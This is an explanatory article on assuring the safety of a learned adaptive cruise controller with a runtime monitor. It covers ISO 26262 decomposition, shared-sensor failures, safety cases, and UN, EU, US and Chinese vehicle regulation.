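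ISO 26262 lets engineers lower the safety integrity level (ASIL) of a requirement by assigning it to two parts. *Architecting Safe Automated Driving with Legacy Platforms* (2020) describes this as a way to use elements that cannot meet the full rigour on their own. An ASIL C requirement can become B(C) for one part and A(C) for the other, with the original level in brackets. The standard also permits C(C) and QM(C), in which case the monitor must meet the full ASIL C requirement and engineers can develop the network by ordinary methods. *Taming Silent Failures* (2025) uses similar reasoning for its runtime monitor, which detects failures of an AI component and triggers a safe state.

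*On the Application of ISO 26262 in Control Design for Automated Vehicles* (2018) explains that the division is valid only if each part can satisfy the requirement by itself. A monitor that only sounds a buzzer cannot do this because it depends on the driver. A monitor that brakes at 3 m/s² cannot do it either if the lead car may brake at 8 m/s² and the following distance is ordinary. The monitor therefore needs either strong brakes or the authority to keep a longer gap.

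Engineers also have to define the safe state that the monitor brings about. In the analysis of conventional cruise control, this state is "disengaged". Switching off stops the unwanted acceleration, but the ego car keeps closing on a slower lead car until the driver acts. At a closing speed of 10 m/s, if the driver takes 1.5 seconds to react, the gap shrinks by 15 m before the brakes engage. For adaptive cruise control, a better safe state is one where the car has restored a safe gap or stopped, and the driver has been warned.

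If the monitor can brake hard, it could do so on an empty road, which is another hazard. The network can't prevent this if the monitor can override it, so the monitor alone must meet the requirement to avoid it. Abbaspour and colleagues list certain types of unwanted deceleration at ASIL D, above the level of the original hazard in this example. Limiting the monitor's braking force would lower the risk of being hit from behind, but the fallback would then need a longer gap to the vehicle ahead.

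### Why one shared camera is a problem

ISO 26262 requires the network and the monitor to be sufficiently independent, and Part 9 covers the analysis of failures they may have in common. Suppose each fails in one of every 1,000 hard stops by a lead car. If the failures are independent, both fail together in one of every million stops. But if a tenth of each part's failures come from a distance estimate they share, both fail in about one of every 10,000 stops, a hundred times as often. Improving the rest of the monitor would hardly change that rate.

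Separate software is therefore not enough, because the network and the monitor can still depend on the same camera. If glare makes that camera overestimate the gap, the network follows too closely and the monitor computes its bounds from the wrong distance. Chen and colleagues showed this effect in openpilot simulations where emergency braking used the same false distance as the cruise control.

A radar that only the monitor uses would remove this shared cause. The monitor and the network could still share a power supply, brake hardware and a computer. If they run on one processor, a network that takes too long can delay the monitor past its deadline. An interval observer adds a less obvious link because its auxiliary networks use the controller's weights. If both programs read those weights from the same memory, a corrupted weight changes both the command and the bounds on it. The monitor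 should keep its own copy of the weights and check that the two copies agree.

Even with a valid division under ISO 26262, engineers must also analyse the monitor under ISO 21448 and show that it handles the conditions in which the sensors perform badly. This is because a camera can make mistakes without having a fault, for example in glare.

### A safety case for the monitor

UL Standards & Engagement's *Autonomous Trucking Incorporated Into Third Edition of UL 4600* (2023) defines a safety case as a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe for a particular use in a specified environment. Engineers often diagram the argument in goal structuring notation, which splits each claim into smaller claims until each is supported by evidence. AMLAS provides templates for such arguments about machine learning. *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles*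 (2025) criticises AMLAS for concentrating on evidence from development, whereas a runtime monitor also produces evidence during driving.

For the cruise controller, the top claim is that the ego car can always stop behind the lead car. It rests on five smaller claims:

| Claim | Evidence needed | What could defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| The car model is accurate enough | Tests that compare predicted with measured motion for different loads and roads; recordings of other drivers' hard stops | A lead driver who brakes harder than anyone in the recordings |
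| The noise limits hold | Sensor readings compared with a more accurate reference in all expected conditions | Rare large errors and missed vehicles |
| The bounds are sound | A proof, and a check that the installed software meets each of its conditions | A missing condition or a rounding error |
| The fallback stops in time | Braking tests from the worst state in which the monitor may still wait | Ice, worn tyres or slow brakes |
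| The computation meets its deadline | An analysis of the slowest possible run on the car's own computer | A solver with no useful time limit |

The argument fails if any one of its claims is false. Soundness is the easiest to establish, because a proof checker can verify the mathematics once for all journeys, but someone still has to check the installed numbers. Lan's printed gains violated a condition that the published theorem omitted, and a simple program that tested the sign of each entry would have found the error.

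The evidence needed to show that a method meets the deadline depends on the method. Auxiliary networks perform the same number of operations at every step, so engineers can calculate their longest running time. The number of operations in mixed-integer optimisation varies, so the safety case would have to rely on the auxiliary networks whenever the solver runs out of time.

Engineers can test the car's own brakes on a track. Alan and colleagues learned only from such tests that their truck responded more slowly than their model assumed. The carmaker cannot control the lead car's brakes, but engineers can assume a limit on its braking close to what tyres can physically deliver and accept the longer gap this requires.

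The noise limits are the hardest to support, particularly for a camera, because the errors that matter are rare. Suppose the whole system may violate its safety property once in 10,000 hours, and engineers allot half of that allowance to noise. They must then show that the sensor exceeds its limit less than once in 20,000 hours. To show this with 95% confidence, they would need about 60,000 hours of representative driving without a violation. Each car in a fleet of 100 would have to drive 600 hours, with reference sensors more accurate than the ones under test.

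A second, independent sensor makes the requirements easier to meet, since a dangerous error then requires both sensors to be wrong at once. However, engineers need data on joint errors to show that the sensors are independent, because heavy spray or snow may affect both.

### UN rules for driver assistance

In countries that apply UN vehicle regulations, an authority approves a type of vehicle before the manufacturer sells it. Regulation No. 171 on driver control assistance has been in force since 22 September 2024. It applies only to systems that give sustained help with both speed and steering, so it covers an adaptive cruise controller combined with lane centring but not the same controller alone.

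UNECE requires the manufacturer to describe the conditions in which the system works, called system boundaries, and to explain how the system detects that it has left them, but does not prescribe an algorithm. If the system can't detect a boundary, the manufacturer must justify to the authority why this does not make the system unsafe. A carmaker with a state-bounding monitor could declare the assumed noise limit as a system boundary, but it would then have to explain what happens in fog that the car fails to recognise.

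The regulation also requires a safety concept that covers operation with and without faults, similar to the division between ISO 26262 and ISO 21448. If a backup takes over after a fault, the manufacturer must explain how the changeover works and how effective the backup is. The authority audits this analysis and may run its own tests. A risk counts as unreasonable if it is higher overall than for a manually driven vehicle in comparable situations.

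Where the regulation says "shall", the system must always comply, while "shall aim to" allows for circumstances in which it cannot. The weaker wording applies to keeping an appropriate distance from other road users and to avoiding a collision that the system has detected. A proof that the car always keeps its braking distance would therefore go beyond what the regulation requires.

Later amendments mainly expand what the systems may do. The responsible committee adopted a second series of amendments in June 2026, according to UNECE's *Highlights from WP.29 AC.1, AC.2 and AC.3 (June 2026)*. These allow a car to start manoeuvres such as overtaking without the driver's explicit confirmation, according to *UN endorsement of new assisted driving rules* (2026) by the European Transport Safety Council (ETSC). Drivers may take their hands off the wheel on motorways but must keep them on it elsewhere.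 ETSC objects that checking where drivers look does not show whether they are paying attention. Norway warned that the changes might bring assistance too close to automated driving, in the session documented in UNECE's *ADAS task force status report to GRVA* (2026).

### Automated driving, and the rules in the EU, the US and China

Separate UN rules for systems that perform the whole driving task will require manufacturers to show that the system poses no unreasonable risk, submit their safety management to audits and monitor performance after sale. The UN's vehicle forum adopted the rules in June 2026, but the binding regulation is not yet in force. The UN notified member countries on 30 July that the regulation will count as adopted after six months unless more than a fifth of them object (United Nations, 2026). A UN official told AFP to expect the regulation in January 2027, according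 to a report carried by CTV News.

The forum also established a parallel Global Technical Regulation, which suits countries such as the US that do not use UN approvals. UNECE's *ADS* (2026) lists its main requirements as a safety management system, a safety case, and tests in simulation, on tracks and on real roads. Neither set of rules applies to cruise control that a driver supervises.

The EU's AI Act of 2024 affects vehicles only indirectly. Article 2 exempts AI safety components covered by the EU's vehicle approval laws from most of the Act, including the duties for high-risk systems. Articles 107 and 109 require the European Commission to take the Act's requirements into account when it writes new technical rules for vehicles. A learned cruise controller therefore goes through vehicle approval and needs no separate assessment under the AI Act.

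In the US, manufacturers certify their own vehicles under a 1966 law, and no authority approves a design before sale. No federal safety standard sets a following distance for adaptive cruise control. Oversight happens mostly after sale. According to NHTSA, either the agency or the manufacturer may issue a recall once it determines that a defect poses a safety risk. Since 2021, manufacturers have also had to report certain crashes involving driver assistance. ETSC argues that Europe lacks an equivalent, and it wants an EU agency to investigate such crashes independently.

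A recall system does not require a carmaker to prove a learned controller safe in advance, but a monitor's records could help investigators later. If the car stores its bounds and alarms, investigators can see whether the network chose a bad command, a sensor exceeded its limit, or the lead car braked harder than assumed.

In September 2025, China published a draft mandatory national standard for combined driver assistance, its term for systems that control speed and steering together, with rules planned to start in 2027. In January 2026, China's representative told the UN working party that the country was still developing its standard and was following Regulation No. 171 closely. He also asked whether anyone had evidence that earlier versions of the regulation were safe enough before the UN made further amendments. According to UNECE, the chair of the task force that drafts the amendments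 replied that each new series adds uses and is not meant to correct safety problems in earlier versions.

### Fixed limits or safety cases?

Regulators can prescribe technical limits, such as a minimum time gap, or require manufacturers to justify their own design. Regulation No. 157 on automated lane keeping prescribes limits through a distance table and a cut-in formula. Regulation No. 171 moved away from prescribing limits because an older steering regulation had needed detailed requirements for each new use.

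A fixed limit is easy to test and applies equally to every manufacturer. If regulators also set the braking values, as Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues propose, manufacturers' safety proofs become comparable. Otherwise, two carmakers might each present a valid proof, one assuming that lead cars brake at 5 m/s² and the other at 8 m/s². Their cars would need very different gaps, but buyers would see both described as safe.

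But a limit covers only the situations its writers anticipated. A car can keep the prescribed gap on every test and still fail to detect a stationary vehicle in the dark. Philip Koopman, who led the development of UL 4600, argues in an Underwriters Laboratories announcement that safety cases help ensure safety "without overly constraining the use of this quickly evolving technology". Siddartha Khastgir of the University of Warwick likewise welcomed the UN's technology-neutral approach to automated driving. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) notes that the UN chose a safety case over a single performance threshold.

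The weakness of safety cases is that manufacturers write them and choose the assumptions, so an authority with less expertise has to find the gaps. Outsiders can rarely help because Regulation No. 171 lets manufacturers keep the detailed analysis confidential as long as the authority can inspect it. The motoring federation FIA supports the new UN rules but, in *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted*, calls them a beginning and not a definitive validation of the technology.

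The two approaches suit different assumptions behind a monitor's state bounds. Regulators are better placed to set the lead car's assumed braking, because it describes other people's cars and should be the same for everyone. Sensor errors, brake delays and computing times vary between designs, so no single number would suit them all. A manufacturer can justify its own values for these in a safety case, provided that the authority sees the data and can repeat the most important tests.
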